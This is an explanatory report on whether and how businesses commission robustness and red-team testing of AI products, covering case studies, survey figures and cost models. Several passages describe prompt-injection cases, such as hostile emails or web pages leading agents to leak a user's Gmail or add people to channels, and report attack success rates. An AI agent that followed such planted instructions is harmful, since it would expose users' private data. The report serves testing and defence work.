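# How businesses decide whether to commission robustness testing for AI products

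## What robustness testing is and when a company would buy it

Robustness testing checks whether an AI system still meets a stated standard of behaviour when its inputs or operating conditions change. A company usually knows how well its product handles the kind of data its developers expected, but customers also photograph documents in bad light, mix two languages, paste in text written by strangers, or try to talk the product into something it should refuse. A robustness test creates such conditions on purpose and measures the result. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness, but many products are not in that category and may be tested only if someone proposes a test, finds the money and gives the testers access.

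Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs change. Researchers separate changes that occur naturally from changes that an attacker makes. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) lists sensor noise, image compression, lighting, weather and drift as natural changes. Drift is a gradual change in the data a product receives, so that it differs more and more from the data the product learned from. An attacker designs inputs to mislead the system, and testers call the search for such inputs adversarial testing, or red teaming. The two kinds of change need different methods because a tester can estimate how often fog or a typing error will occur, whereas an attacker looks for one input that works and then reuses it.

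### What a claim of robustness has to name

A vendor (the company that builds and sells a product) makes no checkable claim by simply calling the product "robust". *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines a robustness claim as an assertion that an identified system will maintain stated behaviour under specified conditions, judged by a stated acceptance criterion, which is the result that counts as a pass.

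Their example is an image classifier under noise. A full claim, with invented numbers, would be that version 3 of the classifier correctly labels at least 90% of a fixed set of test images after the tester adds Gaussian noise (a random change to each pixel's brightness) with a standard deviation of 10% of the full brightness range. The claim needs the 90% threshold so that a result can count as a failure, and the noise level so that the vendor can't pick one too faint to matter. Passing under noise would not show that the classifier passes under blur or fog, which need separate tests.

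A customer-service agent might be a language model that reads incoming email and can look up orders and issue refunds. Someone could send it a complaint containing a sentence that tells it to forward another customer's record. This is prompt injection, an attack that gets a system to follow instructions in text it was only meant to read. A robustness claim about this agent has to specify the agent, its tools and permissions, the kinds of hostile email, the number of attempts the attacker gets, and an outcome that a tester can check. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) gives an example of such an outcome. A user asks an agent to read a colleague's email and send someone a summary, and the email contains an instruction to add a third person to a channel. The attack succeeds if that person is a member of the channel afterwards, so the tester doesn't have to judge how sensible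 the agent's reply sounded.

Test conditions can change the result greatly. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the more resistant models. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, a figure a vendor could truthfully have advertised. Red teamers then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time. On a separate set of five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

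Newer models do far better, though their results come with conditions too. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by The Decoder, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts on a general benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, and in none of 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external prompt-injection benchmark. A vendor that builds on such a model adds its own instructions, tools and data, so the developer's figure is a starting point for assessing the product, whose own figure will probably differ.

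### One test from start to finish

In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, paired 17 organisations that had generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), designing a test meant choosing the risks that matter, the metrics, the test data, and who or what would score the outputs. Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of combined effort over two to four weeks.

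In one pairing, the testing firm Resaro worked with Tookitaki, which sells anti-money-laundering software to financial institutions. The product, FinMate, writes a summary of each suspicious-transaction alert and has a chatbot that answers investigators' questions. AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) describes the work in some detail.

Tookitaki began by deciding what to test. Because trusted employees would use FinMate inside a company's own environment, Tookitaki prioritized factual errors in the output and staff requests that policy forbids, such as asking for other customers' personal data or tips on closing alerts automatically. The published scope does not include an outsider planting instructions in the customer data that FinMate reads, so a good result would not have shown whether FinMate could resist that attack.

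Resaro tested the system in a secure staging environment, a copy separate from live use. The testers could send queries, run alerts in batches, extract database records and read logs. They had no real client data, so they had to build synthetic cases whose correct answers they knew.

Resaro ran 400 alert summaries: 200 in English, 100 in Mandarin, and 100 with deliberately damaged data. The damage included typos in names, nonsense in previously empty fields, negative ages, and fields that contradicted each other. Resaro also sent the chatbot 300 queries, some ambiguous, some misspelled, and some against the rules.

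To score the summaries, software extracted the facts from each one and compared them with the known answers to measure precision (the share of stated facts that are correct) and recall (the share of expected facts that appear). For the forbidden queries, the score depended on whether the chatbot refused. FinMate's answers had no consistent structure, so Resaro had to write custom scripts to extract the facts. The exercise took about 120 hours of Resaro's time and 30 of Tookitaki's, plus roughly 290 Singapore dollars in direct computing costs.

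The public case study gives neither scores nor a pass mark, and the AI Verify Foundation did not ask for the results. Findings, fixes and retests are better documented for the Comet browser, whose AI assistant can open pages and act in accounts where the user has already logged in. Comet's maker, Perplexity, hired the security firm Trail of Bits before launch, and the firm describes the work in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026). The testers started with a threat model, a map of what an attacker could reach and by which route, and used it to choose attacks. In April 2025 they showed that a hostile web page could get a user's private email out of Gmail when the user merely asked for a summary of the page. Their five general recommendations included keeping outside content separate from instructions and giving the agent no more permissions than it needs. Perplexity's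 security lead said the company closed the gaps before launch.

A retest should then repeat the successful attacks and try variations on them. Comet's experience that summer is a fair argument for paying for this step. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe how Brave, which makes a rival browser, reported a similar weakness on 25 July 2025. Perplexity made a first fix two days later, but Brave retested the next day and found it incomplete. The problem appeared solved on 13 August, but after publishing on 20 August, Brave found that it was not. Nobody had commissioned this work, and Brave, as a competitor, had a motive to look hard. This does not mean the April test was wasted. Closing the routes that one team found leaves other routes to the same underlying weakness, which is that the assistant cannot reliably tell the user's wishes from the text on a page.

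### What testers can learn from different kinds of access

Resaro could query the system and see some logs and records, which is a common compromise. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the range of access auditors can have.

| Access | What the tester gets | What the tester can learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Querying the product (black-box) | Outputs for any input the tester chooses | That particular failures exist, and how often they occur on the chosen inputs |
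| Inspecting the model (white-box) | Weights, internal activations, gradients, the ability to retrain | Stronger attacks in less time; where in the model a fault sits; abilities that training hid but did not remove |
| Reading internal documents (outside-the-box) | Code, training data, design records, earlier test results | Which data or design choice caused a fault; where to aim further tests |

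Grey-box access is anything between querying a model and fully inspecting it. Gradients are the clearest example of why white-box access helps. A tester can use them to calculate which small change to an input pushes the output furthest towards an error, rather than having to search for it.

Testing with a sample of inputs can miss rare failures. If a product fails on a share *p* of inputs and the tester draws *n* inputs at random, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, that chance is 95%, so a clean run of 300 queries rules out only failure rates above roughly 1%. The formula does not apply to attackers, who do not pick their inputs at random. Most testers in the Singapore pilot used a few hundred cases. A guest article by the testing firm Guardrails AI in AI Verify Foundation's report suggests that about 10,000 prompts will catch a failure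 that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence. This looks like a mistake, because 10,000 random prompts give only a 63% chance, and reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000.

Casper and colleagues conclude that rigorous audits need more than queries. That is compatible with *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which defends queries as the minimum access any auditor should have, because they provide concrete evidence of how the system behaves that documents alone cannot. In practice, a company buying a test often can't get access to the model's weights, because the vendor rents the model from a developer and doesn't have them.

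The vendor can give testers access to the rest of the product. Changi General Hospital in Singapore has an application that summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up for each patient. The tester, Softserve, checked the final recommendation, but also compared the facts the model had extracted with an expert's version and worked out which recommendation those facts implied under the medical guideline. These extra checks let a tester tell whether the application misread the report or misapplied the guideline. AI Verify Foundation lists confidentiality, privacy or security constraints as an obstacle in five of the 17 cases, and a lack of detailed tracing inside the application in four.

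### Accuracy evaluation, penetration testing, audit and certification

A company may believe it has already bought robustness testing when it has bought a related test, such as an accuracy evaluation, which measures how often outputs are correct on a given set of test data. If those data resemble ordinary use, the company can't tell from a high score how the product will behave when conditions change.

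A ready-made set of attacks can give a misleading picture of a product's robustness. The British firm Advai tested CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that checks suspicious messages on WhatsApp, and began with 450 prompts from public and in-house benchmarks. These gave a useful first look but, according to AI Verify Foundation's *CheckMate x Advai* (2025), were not a strong indicator of overall robustness, because CheckMate's own instructions and review steps changed how the system behaved. Advai's experts then ran 386 prompts of their own, followed by 380 that language models generated from human examples. Human evaluation took 115 of the 137 hours Advai spent on the project.

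Conventional penetration testers look for flaws in code, configuration and access rights, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in. Prompt injection doesn't require such a flaw. As Chaikin and Sahib point out, the browser rules that stop one website from reading another's data are of little use once an assistant acts with the user's full privileges on both. So a product can pass a good penetration test and still leak the user's email. The same attack can also succeed on one run and fail on the next, so a single failed attack is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for ordinary software. Security firms sell both penetration testing and robustness testing, and a buyer has to read the scope to know which one is on offer.

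In an audit, the auditor judges whether test results, logs, documents and monitoring data support a claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors of the leading AI developers use non-public information to verify the companies' own safety claims and examine the whole organisation. Certification may follow an audit, and *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (2021) treats it as a way of documenting the outcome. "Assurance" is the general term for all such evidence that a system meets stated requirements. Some assurance work covers only a company's procedures, so a certificate based on it may be issued without anyone trying to make the product fail. The Singapore pilot's rules excluded such work and accepted only technical tests of the application itself.

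### The parties, and the moments when testing can enter a plan

The FinMate case includes all the usual parties. The model developer trains the underlying model, which during the test was Nvidia's version of Meta's Llama. Tookitaki is the vendor, although the pilot's documents group it with the deployers. A bank that uses FinMate is the deployer. Resaro is the third-party tester, meaning it neither built nor bought the product. The end customer is the account holder whose transfer FinMate describes to an investigator. Either the vendor or the deployer can commission a test. The vendor can give the tester access to more of the system, while the deployer knows more about its own users and data.

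A company can first consider robustness testing when it writes the business case, before there is a product to test. At that stage it can set acceptance criteria, reserve a budget and make sure that engineers build in the logging that testers will need, which was one of the main lessons of the FinMate test. It can also drop risky abilities so that they don't need testing. For example, if an agent cannot send email, the company doesn't need to test whether strangers can make it do so.

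When buying an AI product, a deployer can compare options before committing to one. Some public evidence helps with the choice of model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes more than 250,000 attack attempts on 13 leading models. Participants found at least one successful attack against every model, but the number of successes differed sharply between models and was not consistently related to capability. A buyer therefore cannot assume that the most capable model is also the hardest to attack.

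A company can make testing a release gate, meaning that the product can't be released until it meets set conditions. Perplexity commissioned its test of Comet before release. In the Singapore pilot, most tests came later. Nine of the 17 applications were already in full production, seven were in beta or with selected users, and one was still in testing. The pilot asked for live or soon-to-be-live applications, so these proportions are weak evidence about companies in general.

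A model update is a reason to test again, even if the vendor changed nothing else. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Rerunning the old test is not enough. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet that CAISI tested was an upgrade that resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor had, but the 81% success rate came from attacks written for the new version.

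Finally, a company might buy testing after an incident. The tester then has a known failure to reproduce, a fix to check and a reason to look for related failures. Blocking the exact input that caused the failure is quick but may not last. Perplexity's first fix for the weakness Brave reported failed a retest after one day.

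## How many companies test, and what the surveys measure

Most evidence on how common robustness testing is comes from surveys in which one person answers for a whole organisation. In recent surveys, the share of companies that check their AI ranges from 11% to 96%. Some of this spread reflects real differences between companies, but most arises because the surveyors asked different people about different activities, several of which involve no testing.

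### Two early studies

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations about how they protected machine-learning systems (systems that learn their behaviour from data) against attackers. At each organisation, the researchers spoke to the developer in charge of building models and to the person responsible for security. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and most worked in security-sensitive fields such as healthcare, banking or cybersecurity.

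The paper's best-known result, given in its introduction, is that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning and wanted guidance. The detailed findings give 22 of 25, also just under 90%, because three government organisations did not answer satisfactorily. The researchers recorded three organisations as securing their machine-learning systems and 22 as not securing them at all. Only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem.

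These numbers don't measure how many organisations tested, since a company without proper tools can still try a few attacks by hand. But the paper describes red teaming of machine learning as unexplored outside Facebook, which had set up the first such team in industry. The interviews didn't cover natural changes such as blurred images or drift, and they included no startups. Because the sample leaned towards security-minded organisations, the typical company in 2020 was probably doing even less.

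This was partly because people assumed someone else had already done the work. Many security analysts expected popular machine-learning toolkits to be secure against attack by default, and one customer of a cloud service expected the provider to supply robust algorithms.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, recruiting them through their own contacts and online communities. Respondents ticked the security measures their organisation used from a list that included documentation, guidelines, incident response and security testing. The researchers analysed how many measures each organisation had. This gives an idea of how much a company was doing, but a company with four measures may not have tested anything.

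Organisations had more measures in place if their AI projects were further along, or if the respondent had seen someone get around an AI system or thought an attack likely. The number of employees made no significant difference. About half of the respondents rated the risk of an attack in the next 12 months as low or very low, which may be why many organisations did little. They had some grounds for rating it low. Although 17% reported that someone or something had circumvented their AI, only five people described what the researchers could identify as an attack on the machine learning itself, and two of them doubted it was deliberate.

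### Surveys of processes and programmes

Later surveys show much more activity. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) asked whether an organisation has "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them". The share answering yes rose from 37% in the 2025 edition to 64% in the 2026 edition. The 64% consists of 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that do a one-time assessment, which will miss whatever a later model update changes.

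The World Economic Forum collected the newer answers between August and October 2025 from 804 qualified respondents in 92 countries. They included 316 chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives who run a company's security, and 105 chief executives. The rest included other executives, academics and public-sector leaders. This was not a random sample of companies, so a change in who answered could explain some of the 27-point rise in one year, though probably not all of it.

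Official British figures are much lower. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the Home Office, covered a random sample of 2,112 businesses interviewed in late 2025, with answers weighted to represent British businesses as a whole. Some 31% were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of that group, 24% had cyber security practices or processes to manage the risks, or about 7% of all businesses. Another third of the group had no plans to introduce any, according to the law-firm blog Alston Privacy.

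The British sample includes firms that were only considering AI and so had little to assess. Of its 2,112 firms, 1,154 were micro businesses, with fewer than ten employees. Answers to this kind of question vary widely with company size. In the same survey, 12% of micro businesses reviewed the cyber risks posed by their immediate suppliers, compared with 48% of large businesses. So the British figure and the World Economic Forum's could both be accurate for the organisations they cover.

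The consultancy BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review asked about "responsible AI", a broader category that covers policies, training, governance, testing and monitoring. Of their 1,221 respondents in 2025, 85% said their organisation was implementing it, up from 52% in 2022, while 25% had a fully mature programme, up from 16%. BCG gives no percentage for testing, but says that companies tend to start with policies and basic training, and that testing and evaluation are often underdeveloped or missing.

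The rise in mature programmes may be smaller than it looks. BCG reported in a 2022 press release about the earlier survey that 25% of organisations had comprehensive programmes. If "comprehensive" meant roughly what "fully mature" means now, the top group has not grown in three years. BCG may have changed its criteria between the surveys, in which case the 16% is the better comparison.

BCG also asked who was primarily holding the organisation accountable for its use of AI. Respondents named internal bodies in 87% of answers and outside regulators in 7.5%. This suggests that a manager who wants to commission a test usually has to persuade the company's own leadership. But BCG counts customer feedback as an internal source of pressure, so some of the 87% may reflect pressure from outside the company.

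McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed people responsible for AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations and converted their answers into a maturity score with four levels. The average score rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year. Among respondents, 74% considered inaccuracy a relevant risk and 72% considered cybersecurity one, but for nearly every type of risk, fewer organisations were addressing it than considered it relevant. Even those addressing a risk may not have been testing, because a bank, for example, can reduce the risk of wrong answers by having an employee check each one.

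### What developers and security teams report

Surveys of people who work more closely on the product come nearer to measuring robustness testing. For *State of Digital Quality in AI 2025* (2025), Applause, a company that sells software testing, asked developers and quality-assurance staff which testing techniques they used on AI products. Of the 619 who answered, 32.5% chose adversarial testing or red teaming, while 51.5% chose usability testing, the most common technique.

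ITPro's *Red teaming comes to the fore as devs tackle AI application flaws* reported that a third of organisations use red teaming, but Applause had surveyed individuals, several of whom could work for the same employer. The 33% figure also excludes people who did not answer the question about techniques. In the wider survey, up to about 1,150 people worked for organisations that were building AI. If those who did not answer the question did no red teaming, the share would drop from 33% to about 17%.

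Applause's *The State of Digital Quality in Testing AI 2026* (2026) draws on a survey from February and March 2026. This time Applause separated human-led red teaming, which 39% of respondents reported, from automated red teaming, which 23% reported. Some teams do both, so the share doing at least one is between 39% and 62%. Applause recruited partly from uTest, its own community of testers, whose members are probably more likely than most software staff to work at companies that do testing.

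Applause notes in the same survey that some teams leave red teaming to the developers who built the product, who can easily miss flaws in their own work. About 30% of respondents said their AI testing budget had grown faster than their AI development budget over the past year, 23% said the reverse, and 10% had no dedicated testing budget. The growth comparison doesn't measure the size of the budgets, so a testing budget that grew faster may still be small.

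Large American companies report more testing in a survey commissioned by Pentera (2026), which sells security testing. The survey covered 300 senior security executives at US companies with 3,000 or more employees. When asked where they direct their penetration testers, 52% included their AI systems. When asked which AI-related scenarios their offensive security programme covers, only 4% said they had not added any, which implies that 96% had added at least one.

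The same 300 people answered both questions. The results probably differ because the second question also covered AI-written phishing messages and employees' use of unapproved AI tools. A company can test its staff by sending them a fake AI-written email to see who clicks on it, but that doesn't show whether its own AI customer-service agent can resist a hostile email.

Academic researchers have asked smaller groups more specific questions. *AlphaEval* (2026) includes a survey of companies with AI products. The researchers invited 50 companies, and the 27 that took part were all connected to one startup accelerator. Seven of the 27 had no explicit evaluation criteria. Nine relied only on inspecting a small set of sample cases by hand, three waited for user feedback after release, and three had structured test data with automated scoring. The seven companies without criteria would have to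 set some before commissioning a robustness test.

Established products are not necessarily better tested. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and studied 20 cases of AI agents in use. In 75% of the cases, the team evaluated its agent without a benchmark (a curated set of tasks with expected outputs). These teams relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions. Such methods measure how the agent copes with its current users, who may never attack it.

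The companies in Pentera's survey budgeted an average of about $300,000 a year for penetration testing across all their systems, not just AI. The advisory firm Kroll commissioned a survey of 1,000 cybersecurity decision-makers at companies with at least $50 million in annual revenue. On average, their organisations spent 13% of their AI budgets "on using AI to test security controls or to test the models themselves". Because this figure combines two activities, the average share they reported spending to test their models is at most 13%. A company could have spent its entire share on an AI tool that looks for holes in its firewall.

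### Why the figures differ so much

The minimum a company must do to be counted depends on how the survey question is worded. The last column of this table gives the least demanding activity that would plausibly justify answering yes to each question.

| Survey | What the figure counts | Share | The least that would count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BCG | Organisations implementing responsible AI | 85% | Starting to write a policy |
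| World Economic Forum | Organisations with a process to assess AI tools' security before use | 64% | Sending the vendor a questionnaire |
| DSIT and the Home Office | Businesses with practices for AI's cyber risks, among those using or considering AI | 24% | Telling staff which AI tools they may use |
| Pentera | Large US companies with AI scenarios in their offensive testing | 96% | Sending staff a fake email written by AI |
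| Applause, 2026 | Respondents reporting human-led red teaming | 39% | A developer attacking one feature |
| *AlphaEval* | Startups with structured test data and automated scoring | 11% | A test set of ordinary inputs, with no attacks |

Survey results also depend on who answers. A head of security knows which checks the security team runs, but may never hear that a product team spent a week trying to confuse its own chatbot. A developer might know about that week but not about the questionnaire that the purchasing department sends to vendors. Both also have some reason to describe the work they are responsible for favorably.

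Many survey sponsors have a commercial interest in testing. Applause, Pentera and Kroll sell testing or security services, and BCG recommends its own testing tools in the article that presents its results. This doesn't make the answers false, and there is no simple way to correct for it, because a seller can use a low figure to alarm customers or a high one to tell them that their competitors are ahead. The British government and the academic researchers, who don't sell tests, got some of the lowest figures, but they also surveyed much smaller companies, so the difference can't be due to sponsorship alone.

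Surveys can produce very different figures for AI incidents. In Kroll's survey, 76% of organisations had experienced a security incident involving AI applications or models in the past two years. In McKinsey's survey, conducted at almost the same time, about 8% reported AI-related incidents. Kroll asked security staff at companies of a certain size about a two-year period, and the two firms probably defined incidents differently. By comparison, the gap between 64% and 33% is modest for something as loosely defined as testing.

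Those two figures could describe the same companies. Suppose 64 out of 100 companies have a process for assessing AI tools. In 34 of these, the process is a vendor questionnaire and a check of certificates. The other 30 also attack at least one AI product. Of the 36 companies without a process, three have developers who do some red teaming on their own initiative. If everyone answered truthfully, the result would be 64% for the World Economic Forum's question and 33% for Applause's.

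The split of 30 and three is only one possibility. Since 64 and 33 add up to less than 100, it is arithmetically possible, though very unlikely, that none of the companies with a process does any red teaming. To find out whether a formal process leads to more testing, a surveyor would have to ask the same companies both questions.

Counting products would give an even lower figure. Suppose each of the 100 companies has ten AI products, and the 33 that do red teaming test two each. That makes 66 of 1,000 products, or 6.6%. Most surveys measure whether an organisation or team uses a technique at all, so a company that tested one chatbot two years ago can give the same answer as one that tests every release. The case studies in *Measuring Agents in Production* are an exception because they cover particular agents, but 20 cases are too few to estimate a market-wide rate.

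### The trend and the depth of testing

Companies are paying more attention to the risks of their AI systems. Each survey that repeated its questions found an increase, and those in the World Economic Forum's and BCG's surveys were large. The organisers have different interests and surveyed different respondents, so they are unlikely to all be wrong about the direction. The British government only began asking about AI in its latest survey, so a trend from a random sample is at least a year away.

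It is less certain whether adversarial testing has become more common. Of these organisations, only Applause has measured it twice, and its figure rose from 32.5% for all red teaming in 2025 to 39% for human-led red teaming in 2026. Chance alone could produce a gap of four or five points between random samples of these sizes, and Applause's samples were not random. Some growth since 2020 is nearly certain, because Siva Kumar and colleagues could name only one company with an AI red team then.

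Most of this activity appears shallow. More than a third of the companies that assess their AI tools do so only once, few of the startups had a structured test set, and BCG found testing lagging behind policy. In ordinary cyber security, too, companies seem more willing to adopt rules than to have an outsider check whether the rules work. According to DSIT and the Home Office, 35% of large British businesses hold Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections, and 12% hold the version that adds an external technical assessment.

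The share of AI products tested for robustness against a stated standard before release is therefore probably well below the 33% to 39% of respondents who report red teaming. These surveys don't support a more exact estimate. A better survey would ask each company about the last AI product it released or bought: whether anyone had tested it under changed conditions or attack, who did the testing, what result would have counted as a failure, and whether the company delayed or changed anything because of the results.

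## The financial case for and against a test

A company that commissions a robustness test is buying information, which is worth its price only if it could change what the company does. The test has no financial benefit if the company will release its product on schedule whatever the testers find, or if it would have made the same repairs anyway. So the calculation has to start with what the company would do after a bad result.

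### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. A company is about to release a customer-service agent and thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent has a serious flaw. If it does, a test has a 70% chance of finding the flaw. An unfixed flaw has a 40% chance of causing an incident in the product's first year. An incident costs the company $500,000 and costs other people, such as customers whose records leak, $1.5 million. The test costs $60,000 and a fix costs $50,000.

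Without a test, the company's expected loss is 30% × 40% × $500,000 = $60,000. With a test, it pays the testers $60,000. They have a 21% chance (30% × 70%) of finding a flaw, which adds $10,500 in expected repair costs, and a 9% chance of missing one, which adds an expected loss of $18,000. The total is $88,500, so testing leaves the company $28,500 worse off on average.

The test is worthwhile if the calculation includes the costs to everyone. An incident then costs $2 million, and the expected loss without a test is $240,000. With the test, the total expected cost is $142,500, a combined saving of $97,500. Economists call the $1.5 million that falls on people outside the decision an externality. The test would pay for itself if the company had to bear about 23% of that amount. The share it bears depends largely on liability law and contracts.

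The general formula for the company's expected gain from a test is

*p* × *d* × (*q* × *L* − *F*) − *C*

where *p* is the chance of a flaw, *d* the share of flaws the test finds, *q* the chance that an unfixed flaw causes an incident, *L* the company's loss from an incident, *F* the cost of a fix and *C* the price of the test. The part in brackets is what the company saves by learning of a flaw in time, here $200,000 − $50,000 = $150,000. It has a 21% chance of saving that amount, so it should pay at most $31,500 for this test. Better testers wouldn't solve the problem, because even a test that found every flaw would be worth only $45,000. For the $60,000 test to pay, the company's own loss from an incident would have to exceed about $840,000.

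Delay can cost more than the test. If the product earns $2 million a year and the test delays its release by two weeks, the company loses about $77,000. The threshold then rises to about $1.76 million, and the combined gain to everyone shrinks to about $20,600. This assumes the company never recovers the lost earnings. The delay costs less if customers buy two weeks later, and it may cost nothing if the testers can work while the company prepares the launch.

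The example also assumes that the company can't fix the flaw until a tester finds it. Sometimes it can, for instance by taking away the agent's ability to send email. If that removes the risk and costs $50,000, the company avoids an expected loss of $60,000 without knowing whether the flaw exists. That is better than either testing or doing nothing. Testing is most useful when nobody knows what to fix, or when the fix is too expensive to apply just in case.

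### The Gordon–Loeb model

The worked example has only two options, to buy the test or not. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) analyzes how much a company should spend on security when it can raise its budget gradually. Its model became the standard starting point for this question.

A company has some information to protect. Its vulnerability, *v*, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra. The potential loss, *L*, is the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability that someone attacks, so the expected loss is *vL*. If the company spends an amount *z* on security, the probability that an attack succeeds falls to *S*(*z*, *v*). The expected net benefit is

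[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

The net benefit of robustness testing is the reduction in expected loss minus the money spent on testing. The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each additional dollar reduces the risk, but by less than the dollar before, and that no amount of spending removes the risk completely. They also assume a single threat, a single period, no fixed costs, and a company that cares only about average outcomes. They exclude catastrophic losses because few companies would consider only the average outcome when a loss could destroy them.

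The answer depends on the shape of *S*. Gordon and Loeb studied two broad classes of function, *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β and *v*^(α*z* + 1), where α and β describe how effectively spending reduces risk. They proved that for both classes the best amount to spend is always less than 1/*e* (about 37%) of the expected loss, and it is often much lower. With α = 0.00001, β = 1, a potential loss of $400,000 and a vulnerability of 50%, the best amount for the first class is about $41,400, which is 21% of the $200,000 expected loss.

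In the second class, with the same α and potential loss, the company should spend nothing if its vulnerability is below about 10% or above about 70%. Spending gains little when vulnerability is low and hardly reduces the risk when it is high. The high-vulnerability case could apply to an AI agent that reads messages from strangers and has access to valuable data. If no affordable defence would make the agent much harder to hijack, the company gains little from paying a red team to confirm that it is easy to hijack. The company would do better to restrict the agent or not release it, although a test might still persuade it to do so.

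### How far the 37% rule applies

Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that their result depends on there being no fixed costs, and that large enough fixed costs would lead a company to invest nothing. Robustness testing has fixed costs, because someone has to agree on the scope, set up an environment and build test data before testers can run a single useful case. In the worked example, 37% of the company's expected loss is about $22,000. But the company could reasonably spend up to $42,000, or 70% of its expected loss, on the test and expected repairs together, because a smaller budget would buy no protection.

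*Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) adapts the model to security that companies buy in steps. Japan's economy ministry, METI, plans to rate companies' security with three to five stars. Three stars require a self-declaration that security experts confirm, while four require certification by a third party. The paper also counts the profit from business that only rated companies can win, which the worked example leaves out. In its simulations, large subsidies for the three-star level can keep companies there, because the step to four stars becomes less attractive by comparison. An AI vendor could likewise stop at a cheap questionnaire if a robustness test would bring few additional sales.

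The 37% limit does not always hold, even without fixed costs. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs functions that meet all of the original conditions but for which the optimal spending is nearly 50% of the expected loss. When one technical condition is relaxed, the figure can come arbitrarily close to 100%. This can happen because some threats disappear once the company has spent a certain amount. If each dollar up to that amount saves slightly more than a dollar, the company should pay for the whole fix, even if it costs nearly as much as the expected loss. However, *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) cites later proofs by the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov that the 37% limit holds for a wide range of functions.

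*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who weighs costs and benefits just as the defender does. In this model, the defender's best level of spending can be as high as the full potential loss, and a small change in initial vulnerability can move it from zero to that full amount. The model seems to fit prompt injection better than one with a fixed probability of attack, since attackers can move on to whichever product is easiest to exploit.

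A company deciding on a test can use the reasoning of the Gordon–Loeb model without relying on the 37% figure. It can ask how much the next $10,000 of testing would reduce its expected loss. This is hard to answer because, as Willemson points out, there is no reason to assume that either of the model's original classes describes any real situation. The company would need some evidence of how fast its own risk falls as it spends more on testing.

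### What a test costs

Prices for general security testing roughly indicate what outside testers charge. TrustedSec, a security firm, says a red team assessment for a company with 100 to 1,000 employees costs $40,000 to $80,000, and advanced work can cost $100,000 or more. The $60,000 in the worked example is in the middle of the $40,000 to $80,000 range. Testing an AI product with one narrow function could cost less. The test of FinMate, the anti-money-laundering assistant described earlier, took about 150 hours of combined work. At an assumed $200 an hour, that would cost $30,000, just under the $31,500 that the company in the example should be willing to pay.

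Sellers sometimes make the decision look easier than it is by comparing the price of a test with the cost of a breach, without estimating how likely the test is to prevent one. *How Much Does a Pentest Cost?*, a pricing guide from the security firm Synack, compares an average penetration test at $18,300 with an average data breach at $4.88 million, and calls the return straightforward if a test prevents even one incident. Leaving aside the cost of repairs, the test breaks even if it lowers the chance of such a breach by about 0.4 percentage points, or one prevented breach for every 270 or so tests. That reduction may well be realistic, but a buyer can't tell from the two prices alone.

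Computing is usually a small part of the cost of a one-off test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of AI agents on coding, web, science and customer-service tasks for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports median model fees of about $800 for running one agent on eight benchmarks.

Repeating tests can make them much more expensive. An attack that fails once may succeed later, so Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* advises testers to run each prompt several times and report a success rate. At $2 a run, 400 cases with ten attempts each would cost $8,000. Long tasks are more expensive. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through a set of software-engineering tasks cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three models, and developers may need dozens of passes in one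 development cycle.

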